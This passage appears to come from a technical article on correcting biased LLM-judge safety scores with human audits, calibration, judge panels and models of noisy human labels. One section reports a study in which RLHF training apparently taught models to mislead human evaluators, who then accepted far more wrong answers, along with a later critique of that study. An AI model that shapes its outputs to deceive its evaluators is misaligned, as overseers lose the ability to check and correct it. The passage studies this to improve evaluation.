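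Some calibrations transfer well. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) used judges to estimate Elo ratings, which rank models by the outcomes of head-to-head comparisons. Researchers fitted the calibration on one collection of human votes and applied it to two others. With five judges, the average rating errors on those two collections were 23.9 and 32.3 points, compared with 23.0 and 32.0 when the calibration was fitted on each collection directly. These averages leave out judges from the Qwen family, for which the method had failed.

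Confidence intervals meant to contain the true rating 90% of the time did so only 71.2% and 82.4% of the time on new collections of votes. Resetting their width with human votes from those collections raised coverage to about 94%, without any change to the calibration. The paper tested calibrations across collections of votes, not across graded models, so its small rating errors don't show that Model A's labels would work for Model C.

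### Why epidemiologists get better results

Regression calibration has a better record with external data in epidemiology. In their 2026 paper, Li and colleagues prove that a calibration from another study usually leaves less bias than no correction, even when the two populations differ. In their simulations, the true effect of an exposure was 1.0, and analysis of the questionnaire answers alone gave 0.41. The main study had 10,000 people and the external study 500. The corrected estimate depended on how much the true exposure varied in the external study:

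| External study | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| Same as the main study | 1.00 |
| Different mean and shape, same variance | 1.01 |
| Variance 20% higher | 0.90 |
| Variance 50% higher | 0.80 |

A similar pattern appears in data on exercise and heart disease from 18,510 men. The uncorrected estimate of the effect was −0.06. Calibrating with 484 men from the same study gave −0.19, and calibrating with 187 men from a separate health plan gave −0.10. If −0.19 is right, the outside calibration removed about a third of the bias.

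This result doesn't carry over to judges, partly because it concerns a slope. If everyone in the external study exercised an hour more, the average would change, but the relationship between exercise and heart disease would not. A safety score is itself an average, so the evaluator needs to detect such a shift. The consequence for Model B was that regression calibration left its score further from the truth than the uncorrected score, even though the judge's error rates were unchanged.

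The proof also assumes that people misreport in the same way in both studies. The equation linking reported to true exposure has the same intercept, slopes and error variance in each, and only the distribution of true exposure differs. For a judge, that would mean the same sensitivity and specificity on every model, and this assumption fails for Model C.

The correction can make the estimate worse if the questionnaire's error differs between the two studies. In the simulation, its random error had a variance of 1.44 in both. Suppose the variance was only 0.2 in the main study, perhaps because those participants kept better records. The uncorrected estimate would then be 0.83, not far below the true effect of 1.0. The correction would still use the external study's estimate that the questionnaire shrinks the effect to 0.41 of its true size, and dividing 0.83 by 0.41 would give 2.03.

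## Comparing models when the judge's errors differ

A judge whose errors differ between two models can still help an evaluator compare them, as long as people label some outputs from both. The safest procedure is a paired audit, where people label both models' outputs for the same random set of prompts. Several newer methods are designed to avoid labelling outputs from every new model, but they rely instead on assumptions about how the judge's errors vary.

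### The paired audit

1. Run both models on the same prompts and have the judge grade every output.
2. Pick some of the prompts at random and have people label both outputs for each, without knowing which model wrote which.
3. For each labelled prompt, subtract one model's gold label from the other's. The result is 1, 0 or −1.
4. Subtract the judge's verdicts in the same way for every prompt in the run.
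5. Apply PPI++ to the differences:

estimate = average gold difference on labelled prompts + λ × (average verdict difference on unlabelled prompts − average verdict difference on labelled prompts).

Take Model A and Model C, which are equally safe although the judge flags 18% of Model A's outputs and 27% of Model C's. Suppose people label both outputs for 300 of the 10,000 prompts:

| 300 labelled prompts | Model A | Model C | Difference (C minus A) |
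|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label "unsafe" | 31 | 28 | −1.0 points |
| Flagged by the judge | 54 | 78 | +8.0 points |

On the other 9,700 prompts, the judge's gap is 9.0 points. If the two models' gold labels differ on about 13% of prompts, as in the McNemar example, the best weight is about 0.36. The estimate is then −1.0 + 0.36 × (9.0 − 8.0) = −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −4.2 to +2.9. The judge's extra false alarms on Model C raise both verdict averages equally, so they cancel in the subtraction. The audit therefore rules out the 9-point gap without assuming anything about the judge's errors.

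Using the same prompts for both models also makes the estimate more precise, because some prompts draw unsafe outputs from both, and these outputs cancel in the difference. Here the half-width is 3.5 points. Labelling 300 prompts for Model A and a different 300 for Model C, and applying PPI++ to each, would give a half-width of about 4.0 points.

Li simulated paired audits on the web and coding agents by hiding most of the known outcomes. These are the average full widths of the 95% intervals with 80 labelled tasks, in percentage points:

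| Method | Web agents | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| PPI | 17.6 | 19.8 |
| PPI++ | 13.8 | 14.2 |

PPI++ intervals were 13% narrower than intervals from labels alone for the web agents and 5% narrower for the coding agents. The original PPI made the intervals wider in both cases. With 80 labelled tasks, the PPI++ intervals contained the true difference about 94% of the time on both datasets, compared with about 90% with only 20. Li suggests a rough minimum of 40 labelled tasks and Student-t intervals for small audits.

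Intervals based only on the judge's verdicts contained the true difference in 77% of the web comparisons and 80% of the coding comparisons. For the coding agents, they showed eight apparent improvements that the software tests could not establish. Li therefore recommends treating a difference in judge scores as a reason to run an audit, not as evidence for releasing a new version.

Estimating J in the audit and dividing the judge's gap by it works less well than PPI++. On the web tasks, the typical error of the resulting estimate stayed near 6 points however many tasks Li labelled, while the error of PPI++ fell to 1.8 points at 160 tasks. Labelling more of the tasks on which the judge's two verdicts differed did not beat PPI++ with random sampling. It might help more in a safety evaluation, where most random prompts draw two safe outputs, but the evaluator would still have to label some prompts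 on which the verdicts agree and weight the results.

### Why the judge saves less on a difference

Two versions of a model tend to fail on the same prompts. Those shared failures cancel in the difference, so the judge has less real variation to detect, while many of its own mistakes remain. Suppose the judge has the same error rates on both models, and the two models have equally variable outcomes and judge errors. Li proves that

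gain on a difference = gain on a single rate × (1 − r) / (1 − s),

where the gain is the proportional increase in the value of each label, r is the correlation between the two models' gold labels across prompts, and s is the correlation between the judge's errors on them.

Model A's judge had a ceiling of 1.64 for a single rate, a gain of 0.64. If another model had the same unsafe rate and a gold-label correlation of 0.6 with Model A, and the judge's errors on the two models were independent, the gain would fall to 0.64 × 0.4 = 0.26. With the judge, 300 labelled pairs would then be worth at most 377. If the judge often made the same mistakes on both models' outputs, more of its errors would cancel and s would restore some of the gain.

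For the coding agents, the gold labels of successive versions had a median correlation of 0.61. With unlimited judge verdicts, each label would have been worth 1.13 labels used without a judge when estimating a single success rate, and 1.08 when estimating the difference between two. For the web agents, each label would have been worth 1.64 for a single rate and 1.30 for a difference. A general form of Li's formula predicted 1.42 for the web differences. A lower result is expected because the formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both agents, and these judges' error rates differed between agents.

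The number of labelled pairs depends mostly on the size of the gap and how often the gold labels differ. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap on future prompts at the usual 5% significance level, Li's formula is

pairs = 7.85 × (share of prompts with different gold labels − gap²) × (1 − ρ²) / gap²,

where ρ is the correlation between the gold differences and the verdict differences. If the labels differ on 25% of prompts and the gap is 5 points, an evaluator needs about 778 pairs without a judge and 613 with one whose ρ is 0.46. If the aim is only to compare the models on a fixed set of 300 prompts, 217 and 202 are enough, because labelling most of the set leaves little uncertainty about the rest.

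Without a judge, detecting a true safety gap of 1.67 points, like the one reported between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, would take about 1,400 pairs of human-labeled responses if the two models' human labels differed on 5% of prompts.

To compare another model, people need to label only its outputs on the audit prompts, because the gold labels on the old outputs remain valid. This halves the labeling for each later comparison, but it requires that the policy stay the same and that developers not train or tune the new model on those prompts. If the judge has changed, the evaluator should also rerun it on the old outputs. Li warns that regrading a fixed set of old outputs detects changes in the judge but can't reveal new errors on a new model's outputs.

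### Adjusting for visible features

If a judge's errors depend only on features such as length or formatting, an evaluator could learn that dependence from older models and remove it from a new model's score. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, do this for head-to-head comparisons. Their method, ANCHOR, gives each model a score that determines how often people prefer its answers:

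log odds that people prefer i to j = score of i − score of j.

For a judge, the method multiplies the difference by a sensitivity c and adds a bias that depends on the two answers' features:

log odds that the judge prefers i to j = c × (score of i − score of j) + bias of i's features − bias of j's features.

ANCHOR first estimates the older models' scores from human votes. It then estimates each judge's sensitivity and bias from its verdicts on those models. For a new model, only the score is still unknown, so ANCHOR can estimate it from the judges' verdicts. A final step corrects for errors in the earlier estimates and calculates an interval.

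Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 prefers a new model to an older one 60% of the time, which is a log odds of 0.41. If the new model's longer answers account for 0.40 of that 0.41, the models are about equal. Without adjusting for length, we would estimate the difference as 0.41/0.8, or 0.51, and conclude that people would prefer the new model about 62% of the time.

ANCHOR assumes that the judge's sensitivity and bias function also hold for the new model, and that the recorded features capture all of the bias. The older models' answers must also have features similar to the new model's. If the judge has a bias u toward the new model that the features don't capture, the score is off by about u/c. As with Rogan–Gladen, the error is larger when the judge is weak.

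Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena by treating each of 20 models in turn as the new one. They used 23,284 human votes and 187,925 judge verdicts, and described each answer with 12 numbers derived from its text. The typical error in a model's score was 0.182, compared with 0.287 for the next best method, which pooled human votes and judge verdicts without adjustment. If two models were evenly matched, an error of 0.182 would give one of them a predicted win rate of 54.5%.

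The 95% intervals were less reliable, containing the human score for only 14 of the 20 models. They leave out uncertainty in the human scores, which may explain part of the shortfall. In most of the paper's simulations, where the assumptions held, coverage was close to 95%. In another simulation, leaving out a preference for longer answers shifted the new models' ranks.

A similar method for safety verdicts could use features of style, such as an opening apology or a long refusal. It would have trouble with the harmful-sounding but useless answers that Panfilov and colleagues studied, because those look like usable harmful answers. A judge would flag both kinds of answer, and style features would not explain why people label them differently.

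### Multicalibration

Ordinary regression calibration makes the predicted probabilities right on average over the labelled sample. Multicalibration also makes them right within many overlapping groups, such as each language, topic or type of refusal. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to pairwise verdicts, requiring the difference between human preference and predicted probability to average zero within each group at every level of the judge's confidence.

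Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, show that multicalibration is enough for an unbiased estimate of the rate when the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and true labels stays the same. In their simulation, standard methods became more biased as the mix changed more, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the truth. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment in US states and classified political texts from four countries.

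Safety evaluations can fail this condition, even though two identical outputs to the same prompt should get the same gold label whichever model wrote them. A few hundred labels can support only a few broad groups, and a new model's outputs may be more dangerous than the old model's within the same group.

Suppose the judge flags 35% of safe refusals that explain the danger and 5% of other safe outputs. A sixth of Model A's safe outputs and half of Model C's are refusals of this kind, and no unsafe outputs are. This reproduces the judge's specificity of 0.90 on Model A and 0.80 on Model C. Model B, which is unsafe 30% of the time, has the same share of such refusals among its safe outputs as Model A. Calibrating the two groups separately on Model A's labels gives these estimates:

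| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 30% | 10% |
| Ordinary regression calibration | 17.8% | 14.4% |
| Separate calibration for refusals | 21.9% | 8.5% |

The separate calibration reduces both errors but removes neither. It assumes that a flagged output in the second group is equally likely to be unsafe for every model, but that chance is 71% for Model A and 90% for Model B. More detailed groups could help if they separated harmful from harmless content, but this would require many more labels. Linder and colleagues recommend that the calibration data cover the main features on which the populations may differ. If none of the older models refuses in a new model's style, the method has no data on the judge's errors for those refusals.

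### Bounding the error rates

An evaluator may know a judge's error rates only roughly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the unsafe rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, keeping the two judge rates within set limits. The method chooses the three values that make the observed counts most likely. These counts are the number of labelled outputs with each of the four combinations of gold label and judge verdict, and the numbers of unlabelled outputs the judge flagged and passed.

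By default, the limits come from labels on the model being scored, so the method still needs some labelling, but less. Shen and colleagues deliberately use 75% intervals, which are narrow enough to exclude the true rate some of the time, because they accept some bias in return for less variance. For the sample of 300 in which Model A's judge caught 30 of 33 unsafe outputs, the limits on sensitivity would be about 0.82 and 0.94. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the other methods that didn't divide the outputs into groups. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

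The limits on the judge's error rates could also come from audits of older models, which would allow an estimate without any labels from the new one. Suppose those audits put the judge's sensitivity between 0.80 and 0.95 and its false-positive rate between 5% and 15%. Model C's flagged rate of 27% would then imply an unsafe rate between 15% and 29%. This range excludes the true rate of 10% because the judge's false-positive rate on Model C is 20%, which is above the assumed limit. Raising that limit to 25% would give a range from 3% to 29%, which contains the true rate but is too wide to compare Model C with Model A.

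### A regression for the judge and the models

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute put human and automatic grades into one regression. In the framework of Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a grade can depend on who gave it, which model wrote the output, and properties such as length. For safe or unsafe labels, a simple version is

log odds of "unsafe" = baseline + effect of model + effect of grader + interaction of grader and model.

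The interaction measures whether the gap between judge and human grades differs between models. The regression is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, and it can include separate effects for individual graders and prompts. The institute's worked examples all use simulated grades, so they show how the analysis works but not how well it corrects real judges.

With binary labels, an interaction alone does not show differential error. The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on Models A and B, but it raises Model A's apparent unsafe rate from 10% to 18% and Model B's from 30% to 34%. In log odds, the increases are 0.68 and 0.18, so the regression would find an interaction of 0.5. To test for differential error, the evaluator should predict the judge's verdict from the gold label, the model and their interaction. This compares outputs with the same gold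 label and gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each model.

The regression can't estimate the interaction for a model with no human grades. The evaluator could assume that this interaction resembles those for earlier models and widen the interval by their spread, but the assumption would fail if the new model differed systematically from the earlier ones. Li found that judges accepted more failures from stronger coding agents, so the interaction for a stronger new model may well fall outside the earlier range.

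### When a panel of judges helps

Combining several judges reduces differential error if they favour different models. Li's four judges favoured different models on the customer-service tasks, where three exaggerated Claude's lead over GPT-4o and one reversed it. Requiring three of the four to accept a conversation reduced the error in the comparison to 0.5 points on shopping tasks and 2.7 on airline tasks. But the result depended heavily on the voting rule, since counting two-to-two ties as acceptances exaggerated the shopping gap by 8.3 points. Li tried these rules after seeing the results.

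On the coding tasks, the judges tended to favour the same agents. A majority vote of three judges had an average error of 4.3 points, compared with 3.8 for a single judge on average. Averaging the judges' probabilities reduced the error to 3.0 points but did not remove the differential error.

Judges can also share random-looking mistakes on particular prompts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these with ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two grading prompts each. On 1,133 pairs of answers with trusted labels, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206. The standard formula gives

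effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5.

Ten judges therefore carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number above 1/0.206, or about 4.9.

More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of 400 pairs on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training, their average accuracy was 71% and their majority vote was right on only 68%. When all three were added to a panel with three Gemini models and five open-weight models, the panel was equivalent to 3.1 independent judges and its majority vote was right on 71%.

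Treating every judge's vote as a separate observation makes results look too certain. Hossain and colleagues simulated comparisons with 100 pairs of answers from one category. In up to 28% of all these comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately declared a significant difference while a test with one observation per pair did not. An evaluator with a panel should combine the votes for each prompt before calculating an interval, or bootstrap whole prompts. The interval still does not account for any bias toward one model that the judges share.

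A weak judge can still be useful if its errors differ from those of the other judges. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Yanran Li (2026) found that keeping a whole panel can work better than keeping only its most accurate members, given a labelled sample to calibrate their combined verdict. In a paired audit, the evaluator can replace a single judge's verdict with the panel's average. On the coding tasks, averaging three verdicts raised the label-saving factor for a difference between models from 1.08 to 1.15, at three times the judging cost.

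### Regression across many judges

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, used a panel of LLM judges to estimate scores for models whose output people had not labelled. They asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 incorrect student programs and to judge each other's feedback. People checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. If invalid feedback counts as unsafe, most judges had a specificity above 0.96 but a sensitivity below 0.25.

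| Method | Largest error on the six checked models (points) |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, some verdicts missing | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, most missing verdicts repaired | 4.8 |
| Invalid if any four judges object | 2.8 |
| Regression | 1.2 |

The four-judge veto still missed 69% of invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4.5% of valid feedback. Its scores were close to the true values because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled when 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. For a model with 30% invalid feedback, the same error rates would make the estimated share of invalid feedback about 18 percentage points too low.

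The regression applies the flagged-rate formula to every combination of model and judge. With 14 models and 14 judges, it uses 196 flagged rates to estimate 42 unknowns: an unsafe rate for each model and two error rates for each judge. The verdicts alone can't determine these unknowns, because adding the same amount to every model's unsafe rate would leave all the flagged rates unchanged if each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate both fell by J times that amount. Human labels on a few models, five in this experiment, fix the scale.

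The 1.2-point error is impressive, since guessing each model's score from the average of the other five would have been off by up to 7 points. However, the method assumes each judge has the same error rates on every model, and that assumption failed for Li's coding agents. Using 14 judges protects against one judge having unusual error rates on a new model. But if all 14 missed more of that model's unsafe outputs, the regression would probably underestimate its unsafe rate, even if the formula still fitted the verdicts well. Six checked models on one task are too few to show how often this happens.

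### Choosing a method and reporting the result

The first decision is whether people can label outputs from both models:

1. If they can, run a paired audit, using the expected gap and the share of prompts with different gold labels to choose its size.
2. If people have already labelled the old model's outputs on a random set of prompts, label the new model's outputs on the same set.
3. If the audit has fewer than about 40 prompts, or very few on which the gold labels differ, report the human labels alone with an exact test.
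4. If nobody can label the new model's outputs, report the raw flagged rates as a screening result. A feature adjustment or panel regression may be worth adding if it has accurately predicted the scores of labelled models left out one at a time.

The test in the last step is useful only if the new model resembles the models left out. It can't detect an error that first appears with a new style of refusal.

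Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting judge-based evaluations. For the audit of Models A and C, a report that follows it could contain:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Difference in unsafe rate, Model C minus Model A |
| Raw gap | About +9 points |
| Estimator | PPI++ on paired differences, weight 0.36 |
| Outputs labelled | Both models' outputs for 300 random prompts |
| Corrected gap (95% interval) | −0.6 points (−4.2 to +2.9) |
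| Source of uncertainty | Choice of prompts, including those labelled |
| J for Model A | 0.81 (0.70 to 0.92) |
| J for Model C | 0.70 (0.57 to 0.82) |
| Difference in J, C minus A | −0.11 (−0.27 to +0.06) |
| Difference in specificity, C minus A | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |

Fiedler's checklist also includes the sensitivity and specificity used to compute each J. In the last row, the interval for the difference in J includes zero but the interval for the difference in specificity does not, so J alone would miss that difference. If the evaluator had used Model A's labels to correct both scores, they would need to disclose and justify this in the report. Readers also need to know whether an interval applies only to the prompts in the evaluation or also to future prompts, and whether it includes variation between repeated runs of the judge.

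Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim when J is low for either model or differs greatly between them, though a high J for both models and a small difference do not guarantee a correct result. For Models A and C, the evaluator can say that the audit found no clear difference and that Model C's unsafe rate could be up to about 4 points lower or 3 points higher than Model A's. The audit does not show that the two models are equally safe, even though in this example they are.

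Fiedler also warns against choosing whichever estimator gives the most favourable result. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the estimator before seeing the gold labels and publishing the raw gap next to the corrected one.

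## When the human labels are wrong

A paired audit uses human labels to correct the judge, so any mistakes in those labels carry over into the result. Every other correction described so far has the same weakness, because they all move the score toward the rate at which people answer "unsafe". People may mislabel outputs at random, follow a rubric that measures something other than the intended harm, or make more mistakes on one model's outputs than on another's. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not fix any of these problems.

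Here, the correct label is the one a careful reader with plenty of time would give by applying the intended policy. The true unsafe rate is the share of outputs whose correct label is "unsafe", regardless of what the labellers wrote.

### Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels

Suppose Model A's labellers mislabel 5% of outputs at random, independently of the judge. If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, the labellers mark 950 of those as unsafe, along with 450 of the 9,000 safe ones, so they estimate an unsafe rate of 14% instead of 10%. The flagged-rate formula gives the same result when the labellers' error rates are used in place of the judge's.

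With a random sample, all the correction methods converge on an estimate of 14%. In regression calibration, the estimated chance that a flagged output is unsafe stays at 50%, because the labellers' mistakes cancel in that group, but the estimate for a passed output rises from 1.2% to 6.1%. A sample of 300 would contain about 15 passed outputs labelled "unsafe", 12 of them by mistake. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the judge misses a lot of harm.

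The damage is greatest when harm is rare. These are the results for the same labellers and Model A's judge, whose real J is 0.80:

| True unsafe rate | Corrected rate | Judge's apparent J |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 14% | 0.54 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.13 |

In the last row, an evaluator might discard a good judge because the labels are noisy. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* found that errors in the reference always made J look too low. Another accuracy measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, was near zero for a good classifier when one class was very rare.

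Correcting toward noisy labels can also make a score worse. If a model's true unsafe rate is 1%, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 would flag 3.9% of its outputs. Correcting with these labellers would raise the score to 5.9%. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) found something similar when estimating how the features of 10,489 television advertisements relate to an outcome. Estimates from a language model's uncorrected labels were sometimes closer to the best available estimate than those from human labels, particularly for features people disagreed on most.

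### The alloyed gold standard

Epidemiologists have a more reassuring result for reference measurements that contain some error, which they call alloyed gold standards. In *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an "Alloyed Gold Standard"*, Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott (1997) proved that regression calibration with such a reference has no bias if the reference's errors are uncorrelated with those of the measurement being corrected.

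Suppose the reference is a food diary, and someone who eats 70 grams of fat a day records 60 grams in one week and 80 in another. If these errors average out among people who gave the same questionnaire answer, the average diary entry for each answer is still right, and the calibration slope is noisier but unbiased. Li and colleagues model the reference this way in their 2026 paper on external studies, as the true exposure plus an error that averages zero.

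Errors in yes-or-no labels can't average zero for every output, because a mistake always raises a safe output's label from 0 to 1 or lowers an unsafe output's label from 1 to 0. If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, the average error is +5 percentage points among safe outputs and −5 among unsafe ones. Most outputs that the judge passes are safe, so the label errors are correlated with the judge's verdict even when the labellers and the judge make their mistakes independently. Errors in harm ratings from 1 to 5 come closer to averaging zero, but at the ends of the scale they can go in only one direction, and counting ratings of 4 or more as unsafe brings back the yes-or-no problem.

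The condition can fail for diets too. People who understate their fat intake on the questionnaire may also understate it in the diary, which makes the questionnaire look more accurate than it is. If shared errors raised the calibration slope in the earlier example from 0.4 to 0.5, the corrected effect would fall from 0.05 to 0.04. Spiegelman and colleagues show how to estimate the correlation between the two sets of errors by adding a third measurement whose errors are unrelated to either. In their data on exercise, vitamins and fats, the correlations tended to be small, and allowing for them changed the results little.

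A judge can look much better than it is when it makes the same mistakes as the human labelers. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test finds half of the cases, with no false alarms. A new test that finds 80% of cases appears to find 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with the disease. In simulations, Phelps and Hutson (1995), in *Estimating diagnostic test accuracy using a "fuzzy gold standard"*, found that independent errors lowered a test's apparent accuracy, while shared errors sometimes inflated it.

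In either case, the disease rate measured by the reference test is 10%. Similarly, a corrected safety score from a random sample converges on the labellers' rate, whether or not the judge makes the same mistakes as the labellers. If it does, the confidence interval is narrower but still around the wrong rate.

### How often experts disagree

An error rate of one in twenty is realistic for experts. Two experts labelled 84 of the web-agent attempts in Li's study and agreed on 89.3% of them. If they erred independently and at the same rate, each mislabelled about 5.7% of the attempts. The true rate could be higher, because mistakes that both experts make don't show up as disagreement.

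Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa was 0.78 for the web-agent experts. Kappa is hard to compare between evaluations because it falls when one class is rare, even if the raters' error rates stay the same (Walter and Irwig, 1988, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*). Two labellers who each mislabel 5% of outputs at random agree on 90.5% of outputs, whatever share is unsafe. Their kappa is 0.81 when half of the outputs are unsafe, 0.61 when a tenth are, and 0.14 when one in a hundred is.

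Said and Sani report a kappa of 0.692 between their two experts on safety labels. Since about 72% of the labelled responses were unsafe, this means the experts agreed on roughly 88% of all the labelled responses. The judge agreed with the human labels about as often, at 86.7%. Some of the judge's 36 apparent errors are therefore probably errors in the human labels, and the corrected attack success rate of about 71% is less certain than its sample size suggests.

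Li also checked the software tests that served as the reference for coding agents. GPT-5.5 reviewed 489 patches and had access to the issue, the maintainers' own fix and the tests, but not to the test results or the judges' verdicts. It disputed the reference mostly where the judges had disagreed with it:

| Test result and judges' verdict | Disputed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Failed, but most judges accepted | 41 of 175 (23.4%) |
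| Passed, but most judges rejected | 86 of 175 (49.1%) |
| Failed, and all judges rejected | 2 of 69 (2.9%) |
| Passed, and all judges accepted | 2 of 70 (2.9%) |

In 18 of the 41 disputed failures, GPT-5.5 noted that the tests might require something the issue didn't specify. Many of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the reference.

Such errors could explain why judges accept more failed patches from stronger agents only if the tests wrongly failed those agents' patches more often. Li found no sign of this. Among the failed patches that most judges had accepted, the correlation between an agent's success rate and its share of disputed failures was −0.003. Adjusting the judges' error rates for the disputes barely changed how those rates varied with agent ability. However, the reviewer was a language model and may make the same mistakes as the judges, so a review by software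 engineers would be stronger evidence.

### A rubric that measures something else

Labellers can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for infections at the roots of teeth, distinguishes between whether a reference is independent of the test, whether it is accurate, and whether it measures the condition the software claims to detect. An expert's reading of an X-ray is a suitable reference for software that claims to find dark areas on X-rays, but it is not enough for software that claims to find the disease.

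Safety labels can fail in the same way. One model described earlier gives usable harmful answers on 10% of prompts and harmful-sounding but useless ones on another 15%. Labellers who count any intent to comply as unsafe would put its unsafe rate at 25%. Model A also gives usable harmful answers on 10% of prompts but gives no useless ones, so the same rubric would put its rate at 10%. The rubric would create a 15-point gap between two models that give usable harmful answers equally often.

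Agreement between labellers doesn't reveal this error, and neither does their agreement with the judge, especially if the judge's prompt contains the same rubric. When the judge applies a stricter rule than the reference, as in the customer-service tasks, the disagreement is at least visible.

### Labels that err more on one model

Training may make a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people, or an automatic stand-in for them, rate highly. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long text or ten minutes to check a program, and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after training. These are the shares of wrong outputs they accepted:

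| Task and reward used in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rates come from questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase. Lower effort by the evaluators doesn't explain it either, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

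If we treat wrong outputs as a proxy for unsafe ones, the labellers' sensitivity in the first row fell from 59% to 35%. If both versions were unsafe half the time and the labellers raised no false alarms, the labels would give unsafe rates of 29.5% and 17.5%, and a paired audit would report a false improvement of 12 percentage points. The permutation test for judges would not detect this error because it treats the labels as correct.

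Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). On the question task, the program cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model didn't receive the text at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When they repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full texts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the original pattern of reward rising without accuracy disappeared.

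They did not repeat the human study, the programming task or the training with the task-specific reward. Their results give good reason to doubt that ordinary training has effects as large as those in the table. The results do not contradict the finding that matters for an audit, which is that the same evaluators made far more mistakes on one model than on another. Those evaluators judged answers and programs, though, so the size of the effect for safety labels remains unknown.

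### What a second or third labeller adds

If an evaluator knows the labellers' error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct the rate measured from their labels, just as it corrects a judge's. With a 5% error rate in each direction, a labelled rate of 14% becomes (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 10%. But the error rates are hard to find without a perfect reference.

A second independent labeller shows how much error there is, but not whether the errors are false alarms or misses. Suppose two equally accurate labellers each call 14% of outputs unsafe and disagree on 9.5%. If they are as likely to mislabel a safe output as an unsafe one, the true unsafe rate is 10%. If all the mistakes are false alarms, it is 9%, and if all are misses, it is 21%.

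Three labellers are enough, in principle, to estimate error rates without knowing the correct labels. In Walter and Irwig's analysis, the unknowns are the true rate and two error rates for each labeller. With two labellers, there are five unknowns but only three independent counts to estimate them from. Adding a third labeller raises both numbers to seven. In their example, three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. The estimated miss rates were 24%, 36% and 25%, and an estimated 5.4% of workers had the condition, compared with 4.5% by majority vote. But the standard error of the 5.4% estimate was 2.3 percentage points, even with 1,692 X-rays, so a few hundred safety labels would probably give a very imprecise estimate.

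The calculation also assumes that the raters make their mistakes independently. Using the judge as the third rater breaks this assumption if the same outputs mislead both people and the judge. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated correlated errors between a test and its reference, and all the correction methods it compared performed poorly. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) uses several human labels per text to correct for labelling errors, assuming that those errors don't depend on the text's content. That assumption would fail if one model's harmful answers were more convincing than another's.

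*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* uses a second rater to estimate how a labelled feature affects an outcome. If the human labels have a reliability of 0.7, a real effect of 1.0 appears as 0.7, and correcting a language model's labels toward the human ones also leads to 0.7. The remedy is an instrumental-variable estimator, whose standard form is

effect = covariance of outcome and second label / covariance of first label and second label.

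The second rater's random errors weaken both covariances equally, so their effect cancels out. This requires that the two raters' errors are independent and the second label is related to the outcome only through the feature itself. With yes-or-no labels, the standard form overestimates the effect because it divides the real effect by the first rater's J, so a J of 0.90 would make the estimate 11% too high. The method could help an evaluator study, for example, whether unsafe answers lead to more user complaints. It does not correct an unsafe rate, because that is an average of the labels and not an effect.

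### Adjudication and a clearer rubric

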